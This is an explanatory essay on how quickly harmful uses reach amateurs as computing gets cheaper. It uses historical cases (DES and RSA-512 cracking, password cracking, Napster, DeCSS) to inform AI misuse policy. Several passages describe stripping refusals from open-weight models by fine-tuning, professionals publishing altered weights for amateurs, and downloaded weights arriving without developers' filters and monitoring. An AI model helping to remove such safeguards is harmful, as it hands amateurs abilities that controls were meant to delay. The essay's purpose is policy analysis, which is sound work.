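# How quickly harmful uses spread once computing power makes them cheap for amateurs

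## What is being timed

Computing power gets cheaper every year, which lets people at home do jobs that once took the budget of a state or a large company. Some of those jobs are harmful, such as breaking encryption keys, copying films without permission, putting a real person's face into a pornographic video, and stripping the protections from a downloaded AI model. These four came within reach of amateurs at very different speeds. The speeds matter for AI policy because some of its main tools against misuse work by delaying the spread of an ability, so their value depends on how long the delay lasts.

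The practical question usually comes up when a developer limits who may use a new model that can do something harmful, and an official or a security manager has to say how long the limit will keep that ability from amateurs. An amateur here is a person or small group with no specialist training and either consumer hardware or a budget of up to a few thousand dollars.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave roughly 50 organisations, but not the public, access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Two months later Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies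 would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without protections against misuse. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, would catch up in finding bugs in about six months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models that were already out, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best recent open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months.

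These three figures cover different intervals. Anthropic forecast when rival companies would catch up, and Stamos forecast when downloadable models would. AISI measured the gaps between past release dates, and warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview. None of the three is an estimate of when an untrained person could carry out the attack.

### Four dates

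The feasibility date is when hardware available to buy or rent, at any price, first made the use possible. Analysts usually calculate it afterwards from chip prices and the number of operations the job takes, and it may have gone unnoticed at the time. The first demonstration is when someone first carried out the use publicly. Spies and criminals rarely publish what they do, so the true first use may be earlier.

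The amateur date is when a person without special skill could first carry out the harmful use with a ready-made tool and a small budget. The widespread-harm date is when counts of victims, cases or users show that the use is common. If the police or the platforms start counting late, this date will be late too. A lag is the time between two of these dates, so a figure for a lag is useful only if the reader knows which two it covers.

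The amateur date takes the most judgement, and the first thing to decide is the amateur's budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts attackers into tiers by budget, the lowest under $1,000 and the next from $1,000 to $50,000. An amateur belongs in the lowest tier or near the bottom of the next. If the cost of a job halves every year, it takes about four years to fall from $50,000 to $3,000, so a careless choice of budget can move the date by about four years.

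Amateurs mostly don't have to repeat what the first skilled team did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, describes the usual route: a professional team strips the protections from a model and publishes the result, and ordinary users download and run it.

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice of dates matters. The ability in this example is writing a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer.

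| Month | Event | Which date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Rented chips could for the first time train and run a model with this ability, for $200 million | Feasibility |
| January 2028 | A company shows such a model and restricts it to chosen users | First demonstration |
| January 2029 | Another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability | None of the four |
| July 2029 | A free program lets anyone use an altered copy on a rented chip for $300 | Amateur |
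| January 2031 | Police and insurers count thousands of cases | Widespread harm |

The time the ability took to spread depends on which events mark the start and end. It took 18 months from first demonstration to the amateur date, 30 months from feasibility to the amateur date, and 48 months from feasibility to widespread harm. A comparison of model releases, of the kind AISI makes, would give 12 months. All four figures are correct, but the official who had to judge the restriction in January 2028 needed the 18 months. A colleague who offered a 48-month figure from a historical case would have included a year before the restriction began and a year and a half after it had stopped mattering to amateurs.

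The restriction itself delayed amateurs by less than 18 months, because they would have needed some time even after an open release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) measures delay separately for each kind of actor, as the time until that actor can use an adequate substitute for a specified capability. It also distinguishes obtaining a model from being able to use it. Suppose the company had published its model at once, in January 2028, and the free program had still taken six months to write. Amateurs would have had the ability in July 2028, so the restriction delayed them by 12 months. If *T* is the wait under restriction and *ℓ* is the wait after an open release, the restriction adds a delay of *T* − *ℓ* when *T* is larger, and no delay otherwise.

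Delaying one condition might not delay amateurs at all. The times for steps that follow one another add up, as with publishing the open-weight model and writing the program in the table (12 months plus 6), but conditions that develop side by side are all in place only when the slowest is. If renting a strong enough chip had cost too much for amateurs until January 2030, *T* and *ℓ* would both have been 24 months, and holding the model back would not have delayed amateurs.

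### Training, running and the controls

Compute is the field's word for computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the chips and the software and infrastructure that run them, and notes that it can also mean the number of calculations the chips perform. AI developers use compute in two different ways. In training, the developer makes the model by feeding it examples and adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

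Inference, which means running the finished model to answer each request, is cheap by comparison. AISI had models attempt a long simulated break-in, reading and writing up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. At advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far.

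Someone has to pay to train a model once. After that, when amateurs can use the model depends on who can get the weights and what it costs to run them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a developer who publishes weights saves everyone else the cost of training. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and alter, so an amateur who can download one for free may still have to rent hardware or wait for a smaller model.

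Computing power used to run a model can also substitute for some training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, that performed about as well as larger reasoning models once researchers let it use more computation on each answer. A model can therefore gain an ability long after hobbyists have downloaded it.

An open-weight model cannot be recalled, because its developer cannot see or stop what people do with their copies. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Abilities still leak out of closed models, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

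Fine-tuning cheaply changes a model's behaviour by training it further on a small set of examples. Bengio and colleagues mention highly capable models fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples. People can use the method to adapt a model to X-ray images in a clinic or to remove a model's refusals.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Refusals are trained into the model's weights. Filters, monitoring and account bans are part of the developer's service, so anyone who downloads published weights gets the model without them.

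A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Pilz and colleagues identify OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) as the first model to pass 10^25 operations. The count is a proxy for a model's ability, which is much harder to write into a law.

Staged release means giving a model to a few chosen users first and to more people later, or releasing weaker versions first. Project Glasswing began that way, and in October 2026 Anthropic moved its members into a wider scheme with three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for. Open-weight developers can also stage their releases: Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered broader access through its service, and published the full weights last.

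### A fixed level of ability

Much of AI policy is about frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two targets a policy could have. A policy with a frontier target aims to follow or limit whichever models are the best at the time. A policy with a fixed-capability target aims to control a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, in any model that has it.

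Training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Their example is an image classifier of a set accuracy that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Toner estimates that it often takes only a couple of years for a job that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop. She calls the window before an ability spreads the adaptation buffer. Export controls on chips can work against a frontier cluster, which may hold hundreds of thousands of them, but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

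Misuse by amateurs nearly always requires a fixed level of capability. A burglar needs a tool that opens the door in front of them, and a better tool elsewhere doesn't make theirs any worse. The main objection is that defenders will have the better tool and use it to strengthen their defences. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases. Where it does, the level an attacker needs goes up, so an estimate has to state both the level and the defences it must beat, for example an exploit that works against fully patched software of 2028.

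That precision matters because finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it are different abilities, which are easily confused in discussions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* separates them. A model might be an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview in finding flaws but no help in developing exploits. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes partly from differences in the abilities tested. On short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, although AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

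Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources can get out of a model over a given timespan. Here the actor is an amateur with a few thousand dollars, and the ability still has to be defined exactly.

### What an attacker needs besides compute

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, and money is only one of them. The others are technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field in which the harm lies, organisation, infrastructure and time. An amateur scores low on most of these, typically working alone or with a friend or two, on consumer devices and whatever compute is for rent. Motive does not appear, because Zhang's scheme covers capacities only, but a forecast of harm has to include it. In practice an attacker needs most of the following:

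- A packaged tool. Building elaborate software around a model takes expertise, but Goemans and colleagues note that the recipe spreads freely once someone has found it.
- Whatever skill the tool doesn't supply. In weapons work much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and cannot get from a text. Zhang cites research that treats it as a binding constraint on weapons programmes.
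- A motive strong enough to outweigh the effort and the risk of arrest.
- A way to reach victims, such as an audience, a list of addresses or a route into a network.
- Often, further physical or practical steps. A biological attack takes a laboratory and materials, and an extortionist has to collect the money without getting caught.

The number of these that are missing largely explains why some predicted harms arrive on time and others don't. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, recalls in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that many people expected language models to cross a dangerous line in disinformation somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but disinformation turned out to have "different bottlenecks". Sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent did arrive with open-weight image models. One plausible reason is that they require little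 else beyond a photograph of the victim and somewhere to post the result. A propagandist who can write a thousand articles a day still has to find people who will read and believe them.

An estimate has to allow for all this without claiming to measure each item separately, so it starts from history. The analyst first assigns the four dates to past cases where a harmful use spread from specialists to amateurs, then chooses the case closest to the new ability, especially in what it requires besides compute. The next step is to project when the cost will fall to an amateur's budget. The analyst then applies the result to each control separately, because a compute threshold and a staged release fail in different ways and at different times. The last step is to ask whether anyone would use the delay to reduce the harm.

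## Cracking keys and passwords

Codebreaking is the harmful use whose cost comes closest to being computing power alone. An attacker can often copy an encrypted message or the public half of a key easily, textbooks describe the methods, and much of the software is free. The price of computing is therefore most likely to determine when amateurs gain an ability here. Specialists predicted a decade ahead, to within about a year, when the cost of one such attack would fall to a given level. Amateurs still had to wait several years after the price had fallen far enough.

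### Trying every key

A key is a number that a cipher uses to scramble and unscramble a message. The crudest attack, brute-force search, tries one key after another until readable text comes out. A key of *n* bits (binary digits) has 2^*n* possible values, and on average the attacker has to try half of them. Each extra bit therefore doubles the work, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. Any number of machines can share the search, so doubling the hardware halves the time.

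In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated the cost of finding a key by trying every possibility at the end of 1995. A $400 card with one reprogrammable chip could test 30 million keys a second and find a 40-bit key in about five hours. Spread over three years of continuous use, the card's price came to eight cents per key. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so the same card would take 2^16 (65,536) times as long, or 38 years. A company with $300,000 could cut that to 19 days by buying more of the same chips, or to three hours with custom chips.

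### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used around the world, had a 56-bit key. Critics thought this was too short from the start. Blaze and colleagues mention an estimate from the time that a machine costing about $20 million could recover one key a day. An intelligence agency could have paid that, so the feasibility date is no later than 1977, and some agency may have secretly built the machine.

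The first demonstration came 20 years later, in 1997, when volunteers who pooled the idle time of their computers found a DES key in 96 days and won a prize offered by the security company RSA. A second volunteer effort took 39 days in early 1998. O'Reilly's *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998) reports that these teams had up to 22,000 people with more than 50,000 processors.

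The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a machine for the job out of custom chips and an ordinary PC in less than a year, for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine won the next contest in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. EFF was lucky, since testing half of all the keys at that speed takes nearly five days. The group wanted to refute US officials who had claimed that reading one DES message would take a multimillion-dollar network months. Six months later, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the group and a worldwide network of volunteers found the key in another contest in 22 hours.

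Specialists had expected this. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) called the cost forecasts made since the late 1970s "dead-on". In 1996, when a $10,000 machine needed 556 days to find a DES key, Blaze and colleagues expected a machine of that price to need less than a week in ten years' time. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it doubles 6.7 times in ten years, which cuts 556 days by a factor of about 100. In 2006 a German team built COPACOBANA, a code-breaking machine that cost less than $10,000 and took just under nine days on average, so the forecast was out by about a year.

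A home-built machine for $10,000 is still beyond an amateur. On the same trend, the price would have dropped to $2,500 around 2009, but a ready-made tool took longer to appear. *FPGA password cracking supercomputer* (Metro, 2012) relays a news report about CloudCracker, a website that the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike presented in the summer of 2012. For about $200, it broke a common type of login for private networks and Wi-Fi within 24 hours, because the login's security depended on a single DES key. The customer only had to capture a login and pay. This puts amateur access in 2012, 15 years after the first demonstration and 35 years after cracking DES became feasible. EFF had predicted in 1998 that a teenager might build a DES cracker for a school science fair within five years. That was a reasonable guess about prices, but amateurs eventually gained access through a website rather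 than by building their own machines.

### Export limits on key length

While attacks were getting cheaper, US law kept many keys short. The 1992 arms regulations, quoted by Valenta, Cohney and colleagues in *Factoring as a Service*, classed encryption software as auxiliary military equipment. That year the government approved two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, for export with 40-bit keys, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. Other ciphers and key lengths needed case-by-case approval, which DES received for some financial uses. RSA keys, which work differently and have to be much longer, were usually limited to 512 bits.

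Officials can apply such a rule by checking a number, without judging the whole product, much as some later laws count the operations used to train an AI model. Its weakness was that the limit stayed the same as computers got faster. Blaze and colleagues describe how two French graduate students recovered a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape, then the leading web browser, in a few days of 1995, three years after the approval. They used idle computers at their school and paid nothing. Under the 18-month rule, a key has to grow by one bit every year and a half to stay equally hard to break. Blaze and colleagues therefore added 14 bits to the 75 they thought necessary in 1996, and recommended about 90 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

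The government relaxed the limits in steps, and each time it raised the permitted key length, someone had already publicly broken the old one. From 1997 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998, five months after EFF's machine had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. New rules of 12 January 2000 allowed longer keys, including RSA keys of more than 512 bits. Academics had already publicly broken a 512-bit RSA key.

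The limits did little to hinder attackers, who could buy the same chips as everyone else. They mostly weakened the protection of law-abiding customers abroad. There was no technical reason for this, since encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more computing than with a 40-bit one. The controls also failed to keep knowledge in the country. They made it risky to put the design of EFF's machine on the internet, so EFF and O'Reilly printed it as a book, with pages laid out for easy scanning.

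### Factoring a 512-bit RSA key

An RSA key has a public half and a private half. The public half contains a very large number *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who factors *N*, meaning finds the two primes, can calculate the private half and then read messages or forge signatures.

Mathematical shortcuts make factoring *N* much faster than trying every possible divisor. The best one for large numbers, the number field sieve, first collects millions of small arithmetic relations connected with *N*, a job that many scattered computers can share. It then combines them by solving an enormous system of equations, which is harder to split up. The work grows roughly as exp(1.923 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)), much more slowly than with brute force, where each extra bit doubles the work. Valenta and colleagues give rounded figures of less than one core-year (one processor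 core working for a year) for 512 bits, less than 1,000 for 768 and about a million for 1,024. RSA keys have to be so long because 256 extra bits multiply the work by only something like a thousand, as much as ten extra bits do for a cipher like DES.

Factoring is harder to forecast than brute force because the shortcuts can also improve. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* describes how Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored a 129-digit number in 1994, in under eight months, with some 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers. They concluded that October that any organisation willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months could factor a 512-bit number, which has 155 digits. That puts the feasibility date at 1994. Factoring a 512-bit number with the older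 method they used would have taken at least 500,000 MIPS years (a MIPS year is a year's work for a machine that executes a million instructions a second). A team that factored one in 1999 with the number field sieve needed 8,400 MIPS years. The better algorithm had reduced the work about 60-fold, independently of any progress in chips.

| Date | Who | Hardware | Time and price |
|---|---|---|---|
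| August 1999 | Academic team | About 300 computers and a Cray supercomputer | 7 months |
| July 2009 | Benjamin Moody, hobbyist | One home PC | 73 days |
| 2012 | Zachary Harris, mathematician | Rented from Amazon | 72 hours, $75 |
| March 2015 | Security researchers | Rented from Amazon | 7 hours, $100 |
| October 2015 | University of Pennsylvania team | Rented from Amazon | Under 4 hours, $75 |
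| Late 2024 | Andreas Wulf and colleagues | One cheap rented server | Under 4 days, about €8 |

The first row comes from *Factorization of a 512-Bit RSA Modulus* (Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues, 2000). Computers at twelve sites in six countries spent 3.7 months collecting relations, and the Cray then took ten days to solve the equations. The team expected that the means to repeat this would be widespread within three years, "at least in the scientific world".

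Moody wanted to load his own software onto a Texas Instruments calculator, which accepted only operating systems signed with the company's key. He published the key's two prime factors on 30 July 2009, and *TI-83 Plus OS Signing Key Cracked* (Vincent, 2009) reported it the next day. Lloyd (2009) passed Moody's account on to a cryptography mailing list in *512 bit RSA key used for TI 83+ auth cracked*. Moody said that the programs were free and that most of the effort was waiting, though setting them up took some work and he had a few false starts. Lloyd thought this might be the first time anyone had publicly factored such a key to break a system in real use. Within four weeks, volunteers had factored the key of another calculator in the range.

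Zetter (2012), in *How a Google Headhunter's E-Mail Unraveled a Massive Net Security Hole*, reports that an email from a Google recruiter made Harris suspicious. He saw that Google signed its mail with a 512-bit key and thought this was a test of applicants, so he factored the key and used it to send Google's chief executive a forged message. He told Wired that factoring a 512-bit key took him about 72 hours and $75, and that he had factored several. The Register (2012) repeated these remarks.

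Three years later the price was still $75, but the time had fallen 18-fold. The larger change in 2015 was that the job required less skill. Valenta and colleagues automated it on rented machines, and Goodin (2015), in *Breaking 512-bit RSA with Amazon EC2 is a cinch*, described the result as a recipe that even computing novices could follow. *How to crack RSA-512 on off-the-shelf hardware in 4 days* (2022) reports the same job on a six-core desktop PC.

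The lag from first demonstration to amateur use therefore depends on the amateur's skill. Money had stopped being an obstacle by July 2009, just under ten years after the academic result, but Moody and Harris both knew what they were doing. People without special skill had a ready-made tool from October 2015. This puts the lag at about ten years for a patient hobbyist and 16 for a true novice, or 15 and 21 years if counted from feasibility in 1994.

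Extrapolating from past factoring records can mislead, as predictions for longer keys show. Cavallar and colleagues quote a formula, fitted to those records, that predicted the first 768-bit factorisation in 2010 and the first 1,024-bit one in 2018. An academic team factored a 768-bit key in 2009, but no one had publicly factored an ordinary 1,024-bit key by the end of 2018. At Amazon's lowest price in 2015, about a cent per core-hour, a million core-years would cost some $85 million. Mathematicians rarely get that much money to set a record, but an intelligence agency might, so the public record is weak evidence of what agencies could do.

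### Criminal use, and keys that stayed in service

The first recorded malicious use came after the hobbyist and before the novice. *RSA-512 Certificates abused in the wild* (2011), by the Dutch security company Fox-IT, describes nine certificates whose keys attackers had used to sign malware so that Windows would accept it as legitimate software. Another investigator had found a related malware sample in August 2010, and the attackers may have used it that March. These dates are between ten and a half and eleven years after the first demonstration. The attackers targeted governments, political organisations and the defence industry.

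Fox-IT inferred that the attackers had factored the keys because all nine were 512 bits long, and a thief would have picked up some longer ones too. One reader objected that stealing keys is easy, so the attackers had little reason to factor them. Nobody saw them do it, and the pattern of key lengths makes factoring more likely than theft but doesn't prove it.

Microsoft's *Fraudulent Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2011) warned that a Malaysian issuer of some of these certificates had given out 22 with 512-bit keys. *"DarkHotel" APT routinely breaking RSA512* (Baker, 2014) relayed a report that the espionage group Darkhotel was also factoring such keys.

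All of this was targeted spying by skilled groups, so the case has no date for widespread harm. A forged signature is only one part of a break-in. The attackers Fox-IT described also had malware, a way to deliver it and a list of targets.

Defenders could also replace short keys cheaply, but many did so only after an attack was published. In March 2015 researchers published FREAK, which forced modern browsers to use the 512-bit keys of the export era. Valenta and colleagues found that 26.3% of secure web servers still supported those keys that month, 15 years after the export limit had ended. By September the share had fallen to 7.7%. Among mail servers, which had attracted less attention, it was still 30.8%.

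Some short keys are still in use. SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* reports that Wulf examined 476,617 keys that popular domains use to sign email and found 1,726 shorter than 1,024 bits. He and his colleagues cracked a 512-bit key for €8 (the price in the table, from heise's *Emails*), and some mail providers accepted the forged messages they signed with it. Misle (2026) tested 19 mailbox providers for Red Sift, a company that sells email security (*How widely supported are Ed25519 DKIM keys*). Six still accepted 512-bit signatures, more than 26 years after the first factorisation of a 512-bit key.

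### Passwords

A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can guess a password, hash the guess and look for a match in the file. This is brute-force search again, and it runs on the thief's own hardware, so the website can't lock the account after three wrong tries.

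Graphics cards suit password cracking because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for writing general-purpose programs for its cards. That October Elcomsoft, a Russian maker of password-recovery software, announced a password cracker that ran on graphics cards. It came within months of CUDA because people already had the cards at home and customers were already paying for password-recovery tools.

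Carboni (2019), in *Current state of tools for making parallelized bruteforcing easier on multiple FPGAs?*, links to an Ars Technica report of December 2012 on a cluster of 25 graphics cards that could crack every standard (eight-character) Windows password in six hours. With 95 possible characters, there are 95^8 such passwords, or about 6.6 quadrillion, so trying them all takes about as many guesses as trying every 53-bit key. To finish in six hours, the cluster had to make about 300 billion guesses a second.

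Windows used a fast hash, which helped the attacker. A remedy had existed since 1999, when Niels Provos and David Mazières published bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash with an adjustable setting. Each step up doubles the work per guess, as if every password were one bit longer, but gives users nothing more to remember. If a website picks a setting at which each guess takes a million times as much work, its users wait a fraction of a second at login, while the cluster's six-hour search would take about 680 years. The website can raise the setting again as chips improve, but every login then takes more computing, and the website can usually strengthen an old hash only when the user next signs in.

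Slow hashing protects a password much less if other people also use it. In December 2009 a thief took 32 million passwords from RockYou, a maker of games and widgets for social networks, which had stored them unhashed. The list soon circulated freely and held about 14 million different passwords. Even slowed a million-fold, to 300,000 guesses a second, the cluster could try the whole list against one account in under a minute. If the account's password is on the list, the list shortens the search more than 400-million-fold without a faster chip.

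## File sharing

Copying music over the internet takes far less computing than breaking a key, but it also requires a file small enough to send, a disk to keep it on, a connection, and a way to find someone who has the song. Home PCs could do the computing by the autumn of 1995. Napster, a program that let anyone type in a title and download the song, came out in June 1999. Within two years, more than 26 million people were using it in a single month.

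### What MP3 does to a song

A compact disc stores 44,100 measurements of the sound per second for each of two channels, at 16 bits per measurement. That is about 1.4 million bits a second, or 42 megabytes for a four-minute song. MP3, a format developed largely at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany, shrinks the song by dropping detail people can't hear.

It relies on masking: a loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in pitch or time. The encoder, the program that does the compressing, cuts the song into frames of about 26 milliseconds and splits each frame into its component frequencies. It estimates how much error the ear will miss at each frequency, stores the well-hidden parts with fewer bits, and gives the most common values the shortest codes. At a common setting of 128,000 bits a second, the song shrinks to 3.8 megabytes, an eleventh of its original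 size. Download times at the full advertised speed of each connection shrink in the same proportion:

| Connection | Uncompressed song | MP3 |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8 kbit/s modem | 3 hours 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 56 kbit/s modem | 1 hour 41 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s broadband | 5 minutes 39 seconds | 31 seconds |

Compression therefore shortened a modem user's file transfers as much as a connection eleven times faster would have, and it required only some processor time.

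### When each input arrived

Fraunhofer IIS's *The mp3 History* dates the end of technical work on the format to December 1991 and the standard's publication to August 1993. Radio stations were already using a forerunner of MP3 in 1991 to send music over digital phone lines, with studio racks bought from the institute. Anyone who could afford the racks could have sent songs to other people the same way, so 1991 is a reasonable feasibility date.

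Home users had to wait for MP3 software. According to RareWares' *FhG l3enc MP3 Encoder*, the first software encoder was released on 13 July 1994, and only very expensive hardware encoders existed before it. Fraunhofer's own chronology dates its first PC version, released as shareware, to 1995. The journalist Stephen Witt recalls that compressing a song took an hour of processor time. In *The Dawn of Online Music Piracy*, he also describes how users quickly cracked the free trial version, which was supposed to stop working after 20 uses. Playing a song takes less computation than compressing it, but the computer has to decode the file as fast as the music plays. The first Windows program that could do this appeared in September 1995.

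| Input | When home users had it |
|---|---|
| Encoder for a PC | July 1994 |
| Player that kept up with the music | September 1995 |
| CD drive that could copy audio tracks | By August 1996 |
| Fast connection on a university campus | By early 1997 |
| Disk space for hundreds of songs | About 1997 |
| Search across other people's collections | June 1999 |
| Broadband in half of American homes | About 2007 |

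The date for CD drives is an inference. Pirates publicly posted a tutorial on copying CDs that month, which would have been pointless if few readers had a suitable drive. Disks in home PCs of the mid-1990s typically held 500 to 1,000 megabytes, enough for 130 to 260 songs if the owner kept nothing else. Witt filled a 2-gigabyte disk in one semester as a student, according to *Tracking down the one person who nearly ruined the music industry* (Christie, 2017).

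Napster appeared seven and a half years after it became feasible, and three years and nine months after September 1995, when a home PC could both make and play MP3s.

### From closed servers to Napster

Pirated music was widespread on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, by late 1995, though Witt says most of the files were short demonstrations. The first organised MP3 piracy group he names, Compress 'Da Audio, released a complete Metallica song in August 1996 on four floppy disks sent by post. According to mp3scene.info's *Compress 'Da Audio (CDA)*, some first-hand accounts say another group, Digital Music Audio, was first. Later in August, a rival group posted a tutorial with a link to Fraunhofer's MP3 encoder and the serial numbers to unlock it. Also in 1996, an Australian student bought the encoder with a stolen credit card number and put it online for everyone.

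By early 1997 the groups were releasing whole albums through campus servers. The most successful, Rabid Neurosis, got new records before they reached the shops, many of them from workers at a CD factory in North Carolina. In 2009 The Register reported, citing a member's plea agreement, that the group had copied more than 25,000 titles. *How Music Got Free*, in the London Review of Books, describes how these files were on servers that only members could reach. Others who knew where to look could find music through chat channels and lists of links.

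This frustrated Shawn Fanning and Sean Parker, two teenagers who had met in a chat channel. Fanning, who was 18, wrote Napster. The program sent a list of the user's MP3s to a central server and searched everyone else's lists there. Songs went directly from one user's computer to another's, so the company didn't have to store any music. Each new user brought more songs, which made the service more attractive to others.

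The record companies' lawsuit against Napster produced some of the best evidence on how people used the service. In August 2000 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2000) that users were sharing about 10,000 files a second. An expert for the record companies sampled 1,150 files and found that at least 87% were under copyright. Napster had told the court that its service "takes the frustration out of locating servers with MP3 files".

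Fanning's program, Napster, made songs easier to find, and it needed no hardware that had been unavailable in 1996. It didn't depend on fast home connections either. Fewer than one in ten American homes had broadband in 2000, and modem users would wait ten or twenty minutes for a song once they could find it. Some of the delay after 1996 had other causes. Fewer people were online that year and their disks were smaller, so Napster would have grown more slowly then. But a forecaster who looked only at the price of computing would have expected mass copying more than three years too early.

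Amateur use dates from June 1999, 34 months after an organised group released the first complete songs, and it soon became widespread. Deseret News' *Napster software application usage soars 500* (2000) cited estimates by Media Metrix, an audience-measurement company, of 1.1 million home users in the US in February 2000 and 6.7 million in August, or one in twelve people who used a computer online at home. Napster's own figure, reported by The Register that October, was 32 million, but it included everyone who had ever used the service, anywhere, so mixing it with the Media Metrix figures would overstate how fast use spread.

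### Closing a central service

The record companies sued Napster on 6 December 1999, six months after its launch. In late July 2000 the district court ordered Napster to stop the copying, and an appeals court suspended the order two days later. The publicity helped Napster. The number of people visiting its website from home each day rose 92% in three days, to 849,000, according to Scoop's *Napster Soars 92 Percent in Daily US Traffic* (2000).

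An injunction on 5 March 2001 made Napster block copyrighted songs, according to HITS Daily Double's *Study Finds Napster Users Down by 3 Million*. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* reports that Napster's monthly users in 14 countries fell from a peak of 26.4 million in February to 18.3 million in June, and that the time they spent on it fell by 65%. The service went idle in July, 19 months after the lawsuit against it began.

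Napster's users had already started moving to other programs. MediaPost's *No Napster?* (2001) reports that US home users of other file-swapping programs rose from 1.2 million in March to 6.9 million in August, while Napster's fell from 10.8 million to 5.5 million. The combined total was 12.0 million in March and 12.4 million in August. Some people used both kinds of program, and Napster's still worked as a music player, so fewer people than that were swapping files in August. Copying may also have fallen more than the number of users. Even so, the injunction at most reduced file sharing's audience for a few months.

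Some of the replacements were much harder to shut down. Programmers at Nullsoft, a software company owned by AOL, released Gnutella in March 2000. AOL withdrew it within a day, but outsiders already had copies and worked out how to write compatible programs. Gnutella has no central list of songs. Each computer passes a search to its neighbours, which pass it on for a limited number of steps, so there is no single operator a court could order to block a song. The search traffic made early versions slow. KaZaA and the other programs on the FastTrack network reduced it by having some users' faster computers keep lists for the rest.

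*The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) reports that the FastTrack network had 3.5 million simultaneous users in December 2002, and that all the major networks together had about 10 million in 2006. Courts could still act against companies that distributed the software. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could be liable for its users' copyright infringement if it promoted its program for that purpose. Liability could close the company, but copies of a decentralised program kept working.

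### Films

Films took longer because of their size. DVD players went on sale in Japan in November 1996 and in the US the next March. The discs were scrambled with a 40-bit key, the length that American export rules favoured. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two anonymous collaborators published DeCSS, a program that unscrambled them. One maker of DVD-playing software had left its key poorly protected, so they had not needed a brute-force search.

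In August 2000, a New York court ordered a hacker magazine to stop publishing DeCSS, a program that unscrambles DVDs, but the order did little to suppress the code. Joseph Wecker set the unscrambling instructions to music and posted the song on MP3.com, which removed it after four days, just after it had topped the site's folk chart (Maass, 2000, *The Supercool Top-Secret DVD-Decoder Song*).

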